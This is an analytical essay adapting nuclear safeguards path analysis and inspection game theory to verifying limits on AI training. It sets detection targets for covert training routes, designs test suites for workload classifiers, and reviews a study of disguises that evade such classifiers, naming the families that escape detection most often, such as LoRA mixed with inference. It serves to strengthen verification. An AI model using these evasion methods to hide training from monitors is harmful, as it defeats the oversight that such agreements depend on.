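| Reprocess it in a secret plant | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Convert the plutonium to metal in a secret plant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

The route through the declared plant has a length of 2.67, and the one through the secret plant has a length of 4.33. The model then gives each route *i* a value to the state, *d*ᵢ = *l*₁/*l*ᵢ, where *l*ᵢ is the route's length and *l*₁ is the length of the shortest route. The shorter route has a value of 1 and the longer one 0.62. These values describe how attractive each route would be if nobody inspected it.

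Detection comes in separately. For each edge and technical objective, an analyst estimates the non-detection probability β. The probability that inspectors miss the whole route is the product of these figures:

β(route) = β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ

If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the diversion, 40% of detecting the misuse of the declared plant and 10% of detecting the secret conversion, their chance of missing the route is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, so their chance of detecting it is 73%. If the state instead reprocesses the fuel in a secret plant, and inspectors have only a 10% chance of detecting that step, the chance of detecting the route falls to about 60%.

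### When a route does not pay

In the model, verification is a game between a state and an inspectorate. The state either complies or follows one of the routes, and the inspectorate chooses a combination of technical objectives. The table gives the payoffs.

| State's choice | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | State 0; inspectorate 0 | State −*f*; inspectorate −*e* |
| Follow route i | State *d*ᵢ; inspectorate −*c* | State −*b*; inspectorate −*a* |

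For the state, *d*ᵢ is the benefit of completing the route undetected, *b* is the harm of being caught, and *f* is the harm of a false accusation. For the inspectorate, *c* is the harm of a missed violation, *a* is the harm of a detected violation, and *e* is the harm of a false alarm. The model requires *b* > *f* and *c* > *a* > *e*. The analyst chooses the values within those limits.

If the state follows a route, it succeeds with probability β and is caught with probability 1 − β, so its expected payoff is *d*β − *b*(1 − β). If it complies, it faces only the risk of a false alarm, with probability α, and its expected payoff is −*f*α. Cheating is worse than complying when

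*d*β − *b*(1 − β) < −*f*α.

Collecting the terms in β gives

β < (*b* − *f*α) / (*d* + *b*).

The required detection probability is one minus the right-hand side. Suppose being caught is half as bad as succeeding on the best route is good (*b* = 0.5), *f* is 0.1 and α is 3%. The inspectorate then needs a detection probability of about 67% for a route with *d* = 1, 50% for *d* = 0.5 and 34% for *d* = 0.25. The values of *b*, *f* and α are illustrative and do not come from Listner and colleagues.

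The result depends heavily on *b*, as the next table shows.

| Harm of being caught (*b*) | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 11% |

Stronger penalties can thus partly replace better detection, provided the state believes that others will impose them. The IAEA did not derive its three levels from this formula, but the formula can show roughly what they would imply. For the most attractive route, a level of 90% would be just enough to deter a state that considers being caught about a ninth as bad as success is good. A level of 20% would be enough only if the state considered being caught at least four times as bad as success is good.

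False alarms make little difference in these examples because *f* and α are both small. They matter more when accusations are frequent and damaging, because a state that expects to be accused anyway has less to gain from complying. If a compliant state had a 50% chance of a false accusation and *f* were 0.4, the required detection probability for the best route would rise from 67% to 80%.

The formula sets the detection probability needed to deter cheating, but a state that cheats despite a 67% chance of detection still escapes one time in three. An inspectorate that also wants to reassure other countries may need a higher target.

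### Dividing effort between routes

Meeting the target on one route can leave too little effort for another. Suppose inspectors can watch only one of two routes closely, with a 90% chance of detecting cheating on that route and a 30% chance on the other. Route A has *d* = 1 and needs a 67% chance of detection, while route B has *d* = 0.5 and needs 50%. If inspectors always watch the same route, the state uses the other.

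Inspectors can deter the state from using either route by choosing at random which one to watch, as long as the state cannot find out their choice. If they watch A with 64% probability and B with 36%, the detection probabilities become 68% for A and 52% for B. The state then does best by complying, and the inspectors cannot improve their expected payoff by changing their plan while the state complies, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

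A different objective would produce a different plan. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* treats the division of inspection effort as a zero-sum game in which the payoff is the detection probability. In the two-route example, inspectors would then watch each route half the time and have a 60% chance of detection on each. That is more than enough to deter the state from using route B, but not enough to deter it from using route A.

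Real cases have many more strategies, since ten technical objectives can be combined in 1,024 ways. Listner and colleagues use the standard Lemke–Howson algorithm to find an equilibrium. They calculate inspection effectiveness as 100% plus the inspectorate's expected payoff at equilibrium, with *c* set to 1. Effectiveness is 0% if the state cheats with no chance of detection, and close to 100% if it complies with almost no false alarms. Analysts can repeat the calculation with different budgets to look for the cheapest plan that achieves a given effectiveness.

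Effectiveness is different from detection probability, and can jump when detection probability rises only slightly. For example, a single route might have *d* = 1, the same values of *b*, *f* and α as before, *a* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1. With a detection probability of 66%, the state gains slightly by cheating and effectiveness is 33%, but with 67%, the state complies and effectiveness is 99.7%. This large apparent improvement occurs only because the analyst has assumed an exact value for the state's fear of being caught. Calculating effectiveness over a range of values of *b* is safer than reporting one figure.

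In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) tried the three-stage method on a hypothetical state, from the spreadsheet of its capabilities to the equilibrium. This is evidence that the procedure can be carried out, but it does not establish that a real government weighs its options this way.

In *Developing a Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, Chen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015) concluded from two expert workshops that detection goals for arms control depend primarily on security factors. How much a violation matters depends partly on how well the other side could respond to it. They wanted political and military leaders to help set the objectives. Such leaders should also help choose the payoffs *b* and *d*, which engineers cannot measure with an instrument.

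### Independence and estimates of time

The product rule assumes that a miss at one check does not make a miss at the next more likely. Two independent checks that each have a 50% chance of detection have a 75% chance together. If both checks miss exactly the same cases, the combined chance stays at 50%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it is 62.5%.

Independence is easiest to defend when inspectors create it themselves, for example by drawing a separate random sample from each group of items, and much harder when two checks use the same evidence. A false shipping record could mislead both an auditor checking the accounts and a satellite analyst who uses the record to explain the trucks in a photograph. Two workload classifiers could also fail together if they look for the same pattern in electricity use. Without evidence of independence, an analyst should credit the pair with only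 the higher of the two detection probabilities.

The product rule also weights detection at a route's first and last steps equally, although an alarm at the last step may come too late. Planners can correct this by counting only alarms that leave enough time to respond.

That correction requires an estimate of how long the route takes. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed both proposed methods of path analysis and historical evidence, and found that estimates of completion time can be very uncertain and biased, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. They also considered whether algorithms should replace human judgement in this work to be an open question that evidence should settle.

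Even for a route that passes the five-year test, an error in the estimated time changes the route's grade for time and therefore its rank. It also changes the deadline for detection and therefore the frequency of inspection.

A wrong time estimate may have a fairly small effect on a route's rank. In the graded example, the secret reprocessing plant has a time grade of 3. If the correct grade were 1, the value of the route would rise from 0.62 to 0.73, and the required detection probability from 55% to about 60%. The effect on the deadline for detection can be much worse. If analysts expect a plant to take two years and the state finishes it in six months, even a thorough annual check may come after the state has its plutonium. Planners should therefore base the frequency of inspection on the short end of the range of estimates, even if they use a middle estimate to rank the routes.

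### Detecting sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors know how many items a declared store holds and how many they have measured. But a secret plant could be anywhere in the country, and an undeclared import could leave traces only abroad. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that many specialists considered it impossible to estimate the probability of detecting such activities. They argue that without an estimate, an inspectorate cannot explain why it spends a given share of its budget on looking for secret plants, and they suggest four ways to make one.

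The analogy approach starts from declared facilities, where inspectors can reach a detection probability of 90% if they use all the available measures. It assumes that a full search for undeclared activities achieves the same, and reduces the figure in proportion if inspectors use only some of the measures, so half of them would give 45%. The method is simple, but measuring a declared store well doesn't make a hidden plant equally easy to find, and Listner and colleagues concede that the result is almost impossible to validate.

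**Bayes' theorem.** Analysts estimate how often each indicator would appear if the state had a secret plant and how often it would appear otherwise. They combine these estimates with a prior probability that the plant exists, and raise an alarm if the updated probability passes a threshold. Suppose an indicator appears in 80% of cases with a plant and 5% of cases without one, and the threshold is 50%. With a prior of 10%, the indicator raises the probability to 64% and triggers an alarm, so β is 20%. With a prior of 1%, the indicator raises the probability only to 14%, which never triggers an alarm, so β is 100%.

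The physical model of the fuel cycle is a starting point for the first set of estimates, but not for the prior. Using the same prior for every state would be even-handed, but Listner and colleagues admit that it hardly reflects reality.

The simplest way to estimate β from past cases is to divide the number of undetected violations by the total number of violations. Listner and colleagues point out that there are few cases to count. A more serious problem is that nobody can count undiscovered violations. If inspectors have detected three secret programmes and know of none they missed, the formula gives a β of zero. If two others exist, the correct figure is 40%.

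**The inspectorate's own process.** Analysts can divide the work into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, and estimate the chance of an error at each stage. A failure at any stage can lose the evidence, so the total is

β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅).

If each of the five stages fails 10% of the time, the inspectorate misses 41% of violations. This calculation helps managers find the weakest stage, but it assumes that the stages fail independently, and someone has to supply the five error rates.

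The process approach is the most useful of the four for improving an inspectorate because managers can examine the work behind each of its inputs. For example, they could plant realistic test evidence and record how often analysts notice it. None of the four approaches gives a figure for secret sites as reliable as one based on random sampling in a store.

The IAEA seems to have taken a different course. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, writes that the agency's presentations up to then suggested setting targets as frequencies. The IAEA would specify how often to carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, field activities such as visits under an additional protocol. A Livermore report, *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, gives a reason for treating declared and undeclared sites differently. The IAEA can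 adjust its inspections at declared sites to achieve a specific detection probability, but it has only limited control over how well its search for undeclared sites works. The report therefore proposes scoring how susceptible a facility is to detection instead of using an explicit probability.

Managers can easily audit a frequency by checking whether analysts examined the satellite images every quarter. But a frequency cannot go into the formula for deterrence, and a quarterly search would meet its target even if it never found anything. An inspectorate could use frequencies to direct its staff and, when comparing routes, use a separate range of estimates for β, such as 40–90%. If a plan works only near the favourable end of that range, it does not reliably cover the route.

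### Targets for three routes to covert training

The same calculation can produce targets for the AI routes. The worked example below is not based on IAEA practice or published AI results. It replaces technical difficulty with lost throughput, the training speed a cheater gives up to avoid detection. A government that can run a large data centre already has most of the necessary skills, but disguising the training may make its chips much less productive.

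| Route | Time | Cost | Lost throughput | Length | *d* | Required detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise training on monitored chips | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Rent chips abroad | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Buy undeclared chips, then train in a secret data centre | 2, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 0, then 0 | 3.67 | 0.27 | 36% |

The state already owns the monitored chips, so the main drawback of the first route is the lost speed. The second route requires the state to pay for the chips, and it may lose some speed by splitting the work among several accounts. The third route has two steps, and the table grades each one. Chips in a secret data centre can run at full speed, but acquiring them and building the site are slow and expensive. The detection targets use the earlier values of *b* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and α = 3%.

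Each target also needs a deadline. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100 chips, with a week allowed for the response, the first target becomes a 67% chance of a valid alarm by day 22. This must hold even for the practical disguise that is hardest to detect. If the classifier is the only safeguard on the route, it has to achieve the full 67%. If inspectors also rerun random parts of the declared work, and this gives an independent 30% chance of detection, the classifier needs about 53%.

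In the formula, α is the chance of a false accusation over the whole period in which the state makes its choice. A 29-day run contains about 8,300 five-minute windows. If any of them could trigger an accusation and their errors were independent, keeping α at 3% would require a false-alarm probability of about four in a million per window.

Unless foreign cloud companies share classifier results, the 60% for the second target has to come from identity checks, billing records and cooperation between governments. If a provider's country refuses to cooperate, inspectors should count that provider's contribution as zero, not as the industry average.

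The classifier does not contribute to the third target. Inspectors could meet it with about a 20% chance of detecting the chip purchase and a 20% chance of detecting the data centre, if the two are independent. They have perhaps two years while the state buys chips and builds, but only weeks once training begins. Since both percentages would rest on one of the four weak estimates, the working target might be a monthly review of chip exports and a quarterly search for large new electrical loads.

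The way the model values routes has a flaw. If the shortest route became easier, an inspectorate that followed the formula would relax its checks on the others. Suppose a better method of disguise reduces the lost throughput on monitored chips from grade 2 to grade 1. The length of the first route falls to 0.67, but its value stays at 1 and its target at 67% because it is still the shortest. The targets for the other two routes fall to 50% and 27%, although renting chips and building a secret data centre are no harder than before.

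Fixing the scale solves this problem. If analysts keep 1.00 as the reference length, the first route's value rises to 1.5 and its target to 75%, while the other two targets stay at 60% and 36%. Analysts should therefore use the same reference length in every assessment. They should also divide similar routes into steps in the same way, since every extra step adds to a route's length and lowers its target.

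The low target for the secret data centre also depends on the assumption that time and money matter to the state. A rich government that wants the forbidden model badly enough may value success almost equally on every route. All three values of *d* would then be close to 1, and the inspectorate would need about a 67% chance of detection on each.

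## Turning the routes into a test suite for a classifier

A target such as a 67% chance of detecting disguised training is of little use until testers decide which disguises to try, how often to try each and what counts as a detection. Analysts who assess nuclear sites' defences against thieves and saboteurs face a similar task. *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies* (Snell, Rivers and Shull) describes a method from an IAEA research project. Analysts define the threat, collect data on how well each sensor and barrier works, and find the routes where the defences are weakest. They then develop detailed attack scenarios, choose which ones to test, and run them as computer simulations, tabletop exercises or mock attacks.

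That method belongs to nuclear security, in which the state is the defender. In safeguards, the state is the possible cheat. The order of work still suits a classifier:

1. Fix the reference violation, the deadline for an alarm and the false-alarm probability.
2. List the routes that the classifier can observe, and write test cases for the ways of concealing each step.
3. Freeze the classifier and set its alarm threshold, using only recordings of compliant work.
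4. Build the disguised workloads and check that they really train a model.
5. Search each route for the variant that the classifier detects least often.
6. Test that variant on fresh runs, in a number decided beforehand.
7. Score the route by the result, and list the routes that the suite does not test.

Freezing the threshold prevents a simple form of cheating, in which a developer uses a low threshold to show high detection and a high one to show few false alarms, although no single setting achieves both. The *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the FIDO Alliance's industry rules for certifying face and fingerprint recognition, fix the threshold during testing and apply the same one to both kinds of error.

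### What each test case records

Inspectors who buy radiation portal monitors, which scan vehicles for nuclear material, specify tests in detail. *Operational Guidelines for Use of Radiation Portal Monitors in Nuclear Facilities* gives a hypothetical example in which the monitor must have at least a 50% chance of detecting a 1 kg sphere of uranium metal, enriched to 90%, in the middle of a pickup truck's bed. The truck moves at 8 km/h between pillars at least 4.2 metres apart, and the example also specifies the background radiation. The monitor must raise fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 passages. A detection claim that left out the truck's speed would be almost meaningless, because a slower truck gives the detector more time.

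The table applies the same approach to covert training. Its format and cases are new, not drawn from IAEA practice or published AI tests. Cases A to E concern a site with 80,000 monitored chips, and case F concerns chips rented from foreign cloud companies. The targets come from the earlier worked example.

| Case | Route and step | Size (FLOP) | Speed | Concealment | Evader's knowledge and resources | Target | Alarm due by |
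|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misuse of monitored chips: training from scratch | 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips, 29 days | False records only | Knows that monitoring exists; no special effort | 67% | Day 22 |
| B | As A | 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips, 29 days | Imitation of declared work | Published description of the classifier; small team, three months | 67% | Day 22 |
| C | As A | 10²⁵ | 800 chips at a time, one year | Small share of the site's permitted work | White-box; large team, six months | 67% | Day 355 |
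| D | As A | 10²⁵ | 80,000 chips, 3.6 days | Imitation of declared work | Published description; small team, three months | 67% | Day 1 |
| E | Misuse of monitored chips: further training of a foreign model | 10²⁴ | 1,000 chips, 29 days | Corrupted recordings of permitted work | White-box; large team, six months | 67% | Day 22 |
| F | Rented chips abroad: training from scratch | 10²⁵, split equally among five providers | 2,000 chips at each, 29 days | Several accounts, each imitating inference | Published description; small team, three months | 60% | Day 22 |

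Case A is a basic check, and a classifier that fails it needs no further testing. Case D assumes that an alarm stops the chips automatically. In case F, testers must score the five providers' results together, because no single provider's part reaches 10²⁵ FLOP.

The entry for the evader has a precedent in biometrics, where attackers hold masks, photographs or videos in front of a camera. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, gives the international standard's definition of "attack potential", which combines the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. The first three also apply to covert training, but motivation does not, because path analysis leaves out a state's intentions. Without this entry, two laboratories could report very different detection rates for the same disguise because one had a student work on it for a week and the other had experts work on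 it for six months.

### One covert run is one trial

A trial is a whole covert training run that reaches the reference violation. It counts as a detection if the complete monitoring procedure, including any step that combines evidence from different chips or days, raises an alarm by the deadline. Otherwise it counts as a miss, even if the classifier flagged some of the run's activity as suspicious.

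The training course in Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) gives a similar rule for attacks on nuclear sites. A scenario is credible only if the adversary can complete the entire mission, not just defeat one component. The course also counts detection only up to a "critical detection point", the last place on a route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. The equivalent point in case B is day 22.

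Scores for short windows of telemetry cannot replace whole-run results, because classifiers with the same window score can catch very different shares of runs. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of the windows from a set of disguised runs. If it flags 60% of the windows in every run, a sensible rule for combining the window results would probably catch every run. If it flags every window in 60% of the runs and none in the others, it misses 40% of the runs.

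Windows from one run also share a model, a disguise and a machine, so they are not separate trials. Rahman and Tajdari calculated their main accuracy figure from 26,496 overlapping 30-second windows taken from 1,396 runs. Even if every run were a fair trial, there would be only 1,396 trials.

Full-size trials take a lot of computing time. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, one run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and 29 such runs would occupy 10,000 chips for more than two years. Rahman and Tajdari's entire collection took about 117 chip-hours, whereas Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

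Testers will therefore have to build most trials from recordings of smaller runs. They could record many separately built disguised runs on a few dozen chips, extend each recording to the length and size in the test case, and feed the result through the complete monitoring procedure. This assumes that the later weeks of a run resemble the first days, and that chips in a large cluster behave like those in a small one. Each route needs at least one much larger run to check these assumptions. A company that is lawfully training a large model could provide this run by disguising part of its own work, and would lose only some training speed.

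Testers must also show that a disguised workload really trains the model. If it resembles inference because it hardly updates the weights, a classifier that labels it as inference is correct, and testers should not record a miss. To check, they should train the same model on the same data without the disguise and compare the two versions' loss on text that neither has seen. The disguised run should reach the same loss after the same amount of useful training. Computation that serves only as camouflage does not count towards the 10²⁵ FLOP.

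The comparison also shows how much the disguise slows training. If a disguised run trains at 20% of normal speed, the run in case B needs 145 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 50,000. The first option gives inspectors until day 138 to raise an alarm, and the second occupies more than half the site. Each is a new test case and may be easier to detect than the original. Testers should discard a disguise as impractical only if the state could not finish the run within the period the agreement's planners consider plausible. Rahman and Tajdari leave the performance penalty of white-box evasion to future work, although it determines which of their disguises a state could use on a large run.

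### How many runs support a claim

If a classifier detects each covert run with probability *p*, independently of the others, it detects all of *n* runs with probability *p*ⁿ. A classifier whose real detection rate is 90% would pass a test of ten runs without a miss about 35% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that the rate is higher. To reduce that chance to 5%, testers need

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4,

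which they round up to 29. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give this formula for equipment that detects hidden contraband, along with a more general one that allows for misses. NASA uses the same number in its point-estimate method for testing how reliably an inspection finds flaws, which requires 29 flawed specimens.

The table gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence.

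| Detection rate to demonstrate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 67% | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

Here, 95% confidence means that a classifier whose real rate is no higher than the figure in the first column would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a passing classifier has a 95% chance of being good enough.

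Testers must choose the column before they start. If they plan 29 runs but extend the test to 46 after seeing one miss, a classifier with a real detection rate of 90% has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7%. Testers who keep extending the test after each miss raise it further.

Good classifiers also often fail the shortest test, which has eight runs per case and allows no misses. If a suite has six cases, each with a detection target of 67%, a classifier that detects 95% of runs in every case passes all six only about 9% of the time. With 17 runs per case and up to two misses allowed, it passes all six 73% of the time. A developer confident in its classifier therefore has a reason to do more runs.

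The guidelines for portal monitors also recommend saving effort by testing with a smaller source and accepting a detection probability of 50%. For AI, testers would show that the classifier catches half of all runs at, say, a third of the reference violation. Five runs without a miss would be enough, and each would cost less. But this supports a claim about the full-size violation only if detection improves with size, which testers would have to check at several sizes. It might not improve, because a larger run may give the cheater more permitted work to hide behind.

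All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent and the detection probability stays constant. Variants of one method are seldom independent. If a team writes one disguise and runs it 29 times with different random starting weights, a classifier will probably catch all 29 or miss all 29, depending on whether it recognises the disguise, so the 29 runs provide little more evidence than one. Changing a single setting, such as the proportion of camouflage, does not make a new method either.

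A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. For *n* runs in equal groups of *m*, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the equivalent number of independent runs is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Six separately written disguises, each run five times, provide about as much evidence as ten independent runs if the correlation between runs of the same disguise is 0.5. Thirty independent runs without a miss would support a claim of 90% detection, but ten would support only 74%. Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, it is safer to count separately written disguises and treat the repeats as checks on reliability.

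The FIDO Alliance follows a similar principle when it tests how often a system wrongly rejects its owner. Each person makes ten attempts, but if there are no errors, each person counts only once in the calculation. If there are errors, the laboratory estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly sampling people at random and then sampling from each person's attempts at random. Classifier testers could do the same by sampling disguises and then sampling from each disguise's runs.

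Testers can make runs more independent by giving the same test case to programmers who do not share code, and by varying the model, the chip type and the permitted work surrounding the training. The result then applies to the range of conditions they sampled, but not to a disguise based on a different idea.

### Scoring a route by its worst case

A cheater picks the disguise that works best, so an average over the test suite can hide an open route. A route's score should therefore be the detection probability of its least detected practical variant, with the false-alarm probability held fixed:

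score = min over *v* of (1 − β(*v*)).

*Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (Cogswell and Huber, 2021) provides a worked precedent. It proposes a way to verify that a nuclear submarine in port still contains its reactor, without letting inspectors on board. A reactor continues to emit antineutrinos after it shuts down, and a detector beneath the hull can count some of them. The count also reveals how hard the reactor was run on its last patrol, which navies keep secret. To protect that secret, the proposal lets the submarine's owner move the detector, for example to anywhere between 5 and 7.1 metres from the reactor, without telling the inspectors where it is.

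Letting the owner choose the detector's distance protects the secret but also helps a cheater, because a weak signal could come from an honest owner with a distant detector or from something other than the submarine's own reactor. Cogswell and Huber required a 90% chance of detecting a missing reactor, with a 5% false-alarm probability, at any distance the owner chose.

The hardest case has two submarines side by side, because antineutrinos from one reactor also reach the other submarine's detector. The owner can place each detector near or far, which gives four possible arrangements. The inspectors don't know which one the owner chose, so they must assume one when they set the alarm threshold and again when they calculate the chance of detection. The actual arrangement and the two assumed ones can each be any of the four, which gives 64 combinations. In one simulated example, the detection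 probability averages 92% and is at least 90% in 54 of the combinations, but it is only 4% in the worst one.

That design would have passed a test of average performance. Cogswell and Huber sized the detector to meet the requirement in the worst case. A detector of about 100 kg is enough for a submarine on its own, but two submarines side by side need detectors of one to two tonnes each. Cogswell and Huber also considered giving the owner less freedom to move the detector, and measuring each submarine alone. Designers of a workload monitor can similarly improve the sensor, restrict how the operator arranges its work, or separate workloads that interfere with each other.

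Differences between variants can be just as large in AI tests. Before Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on disguises, its detection rate ranged from 19% to 100% across the eleven variants of one family.

Certifiers of face recognition systems already use something close to worst-case scoring. The FIDO Alliance groups attacks by production method into "species", which correspond to evasion families. For remote identity checks, a system may accept no more than 7% of the attacks from any one species and no more than 4% of all attacks.

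The lowest observed rate can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making detection look worse than it is. If ten variants all have a real detection rate of 90% and testers run each one ten times, there is about an even chance that at least one will score 70% or lower through bad luck. Testers should therefore use the first set of runs only to find the variant that seems hardest to detect, then run that variant again and judge the route by the new runs alone. If several variants seem about equally hard, all of them need new runs, and the route passes only if every one passes.

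### Permitted work that resembles training

A test should report a false-alarm rate with each detection rate. Busch recommends fixing either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate and reporting the other. He advises against reporting the average of the two, or the equal error rate, which is their value when they match. Both figures hide the regulator's choice between missed training runs and false accusations.

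The compliant test set needs difficult cases too. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 non-training set-ups on one type of H100 chip, and in 101 of them the arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a classifier must also use patterns over time. The 101 set-ups included image recognition and the stage of language-model inference in which the chip processes the user's prompt. Every test suite should include set-ups like these, because a classifier that has learned only to recognise heavy arithmetic will raise false alarms on them.

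If the agreement allows small training runs, the compliant set should also include them. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, an alarm on a run of 10²² FLOP correctly identifies training but is a false positive for a violation. Testers should include many small, unrelated runs on the same site, since together they may look like parts of one large run.

Testers should also measure the false-alarm rate separately for each type of permitted work. If 2% of customers run a workload that triggers an alarm half the time and the rest never trigger one, the overall rate is 1%, but those few customers would face constant investigations and might have to stop lawful work. A cheater could also benefit, because inspectors who have learned to ignore alarms from one type of work would probably ignore training disguised as that work. Biometric testers face a similar problem with make-up, which an impostor can use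 to resemble somebody else but which many honest users also wear.

The formula for run counts also applies to false alarms. To claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm probability is no more than 3% over a 29-day period, testers need 99 compliant periods without a false alarm. That is almost eight years of records from one site, or one year from eight sites if their errors are independent. Ten periods without a false alarm would only support a claim that the probability is no more than about 26%.

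### Held-out families and adaptive testers

A classifier may detect a disguise only because its training data included examples of it. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also test each of their 20 evasion families on a classifier trained on ordinary workloads and the other 19 families. This held-out test estimates how well the classifier would detect a method its developers had not thought of.

The quality of the estimate depends on how the testers divide the families. If two families use the same idea, one on a single chip and the other on eight, training a classifier on one helps it classify the other. Rahman and Tajdari also sort their families into six broader classes of technique, and holding out a whole class at a time would be a stricter test. Once developers have seen the result for a held-out family and adjusted the classifier, that family has in effect become training data, and testers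 need a new one.

A real cheater would try an evasion method, see whether it worked and improve it. Adaptive testers do the same, whereas held-out families are fixed before the test. The international standard *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC, 2023) recommends iterative testing to find effective attacks on face and fingerprint systems. For a workload classifier, the test plan should set the adaptive team's budget of staff time, chip-hours and queries to the classifier, and state whether the team has a copy of the classifier. The team's goal is to reduce detection as far as possible while still completing the training run on time.

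The team should report its best result at several points, not just at the end. Suppose its best disguise lowers detection to 95% after two weeks, 80% after four, 70% after eight and 69% after twelve. The levelling-off suggests another month of the same kind of work would achieve little. If detection were still falling quickly in week twelve, the final figure would mainly reflect the team's budget. A state could spend far more than any test team, but white-box access partly makes up for that.

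The team should also attack last. In each of Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds, the attackers introduced new disguises and the defenders then retrained the classifier on them. This is a good way to improve a classifier, but success against disguises it was just trained on is no evidence of how it will handle new ones. A certification test should therefore end with a new attack on the frozen classifier. If the developers then retrain it, they have a different classifier, and the adaptive test has to start again.

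### What an open-ended search adds

Analysts can make a list of routes nearly complete by defining them broadly, since a state must train either on monitored chips or somewhere else, but they cannot list every disguise that a skilled programmer might invent. The 29-run rule does not solve this problem, because it requires random trials from a known set of conditions, which cannot include methods that do not exist yet. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that real evaders might use tactics they cannot anticipate.

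Biometric certification addresses the same problem by combining a fixed list with an open search. For systems that detect masks and other fakes, ISO/IEC (2020) distinguishes tests with minimum sizes and maximum error rates from penetration testing, in which evaluators vary the attacks and look for weaknesses. The fixed list makes products comparable, while the open search can find missing attacks, which can then be added to the list. The FIDO Alliance, for example, added deepfake videos to its attack levels in 2023, six years after it began drafting its rules.

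An open search proves that the route is open if it finds one practical disguise that repeatedly escapes detection, whatever the classifier scored on the fixed list. A search that finds nothing shows only that a particular team, with a particular budget and level of access, did not find such a disguise. We can't estimate from this how likely a government with a thousand engineers would be to fail.

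Using two teams that do not communicate gives a rough estimate of how many methods remain to be found. Suppose one team finds eight successful methods and the other finds six, with four in common. The simplest formula biologists use to estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap gives 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 methods in total. The teams have found ten different ones, so about two would be missing. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy methods first, which increases the overlap. If it still shows many missing methods, that is a clear reason to continue the search, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few remain.

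A certificate should report the two kinds of evidence separately. For case B, it might state that the classifier caught all eight counted runs of the hardest known disguise by day 22, which supports, with 95% confidence, a detection probability of at least 67% for that disguise at the stated false-alarm rate. It might also state that two white-box teams, each with twelve weeks and 50,000 chip-hours, found no practical disguise that was harder to detect. If a third team later finds one, the first statement remains true, but the route no longer passes.

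## Judging published classifier tests route by route

In a June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, compared with four to eight in later tests of power sensors. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Of these runs, 867 trained a model (421 of them in disguise), 352 ran inference and 185 did other work, such as simulating physics, mining cryptocurrency or rendering video. Software logged nine hardware readings once a second.

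The version of the classifier proposed for deployment works in two stages. The first determines whether the chip is doing AI work, and the second whether that work is training. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed and relies on patterns over time, so a cheater cannot fool it just by running the chip at levels typical of inference.

Attackers and defenders took turns for five rounds. The attackers first manipulated how busy the chip appeared, then reduced its memory use or imitated non-AI work. In the third round they disguised training as inference. In the fourth they combined earlier methods and spread training over several GPUs, and in the fifth they could examine the classifier itself.

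### Average and worst-case scores

The headline accuracy of 98.2% is the share of 30-second windows that the classifier labelled correctly. No run contributed windows to both training and testing, but the training data could include other runs of the same disguise. The figure therefore mostly measures how well the classifier recognises disguises it was trained on.

The held-out tests are closer to the problem an inspector faces. The average over the 18 families without white-box access is 95.2%, and adding the two white-box families lowers it to 92.2%. (In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give the held-out average as 98.2%.)

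| Family left out of the classifier's training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| White-box: LoRA mixed with inference | 43% |
| Training at low utilisation | 59% |
| Automatic control of utilisation | 80% |
| Training mixed with inference | 87% |
| White-box: full training mixed with inference | 87% |
| Eleven other single-GPU families | 94–100% |
| Four multi-GPU families | 99.6–100% |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so it produces a weaker signal than full training.

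The average of 92.2% would pass both the 67% target from the earlier worked example and a stricter target of 90%. The classifier fails both when scored by its weakest family, as recommended in the previous section, because two families fall below 67% and five fall below 90%. Eleven of the 20 families score above 99%, which pulls up the average.

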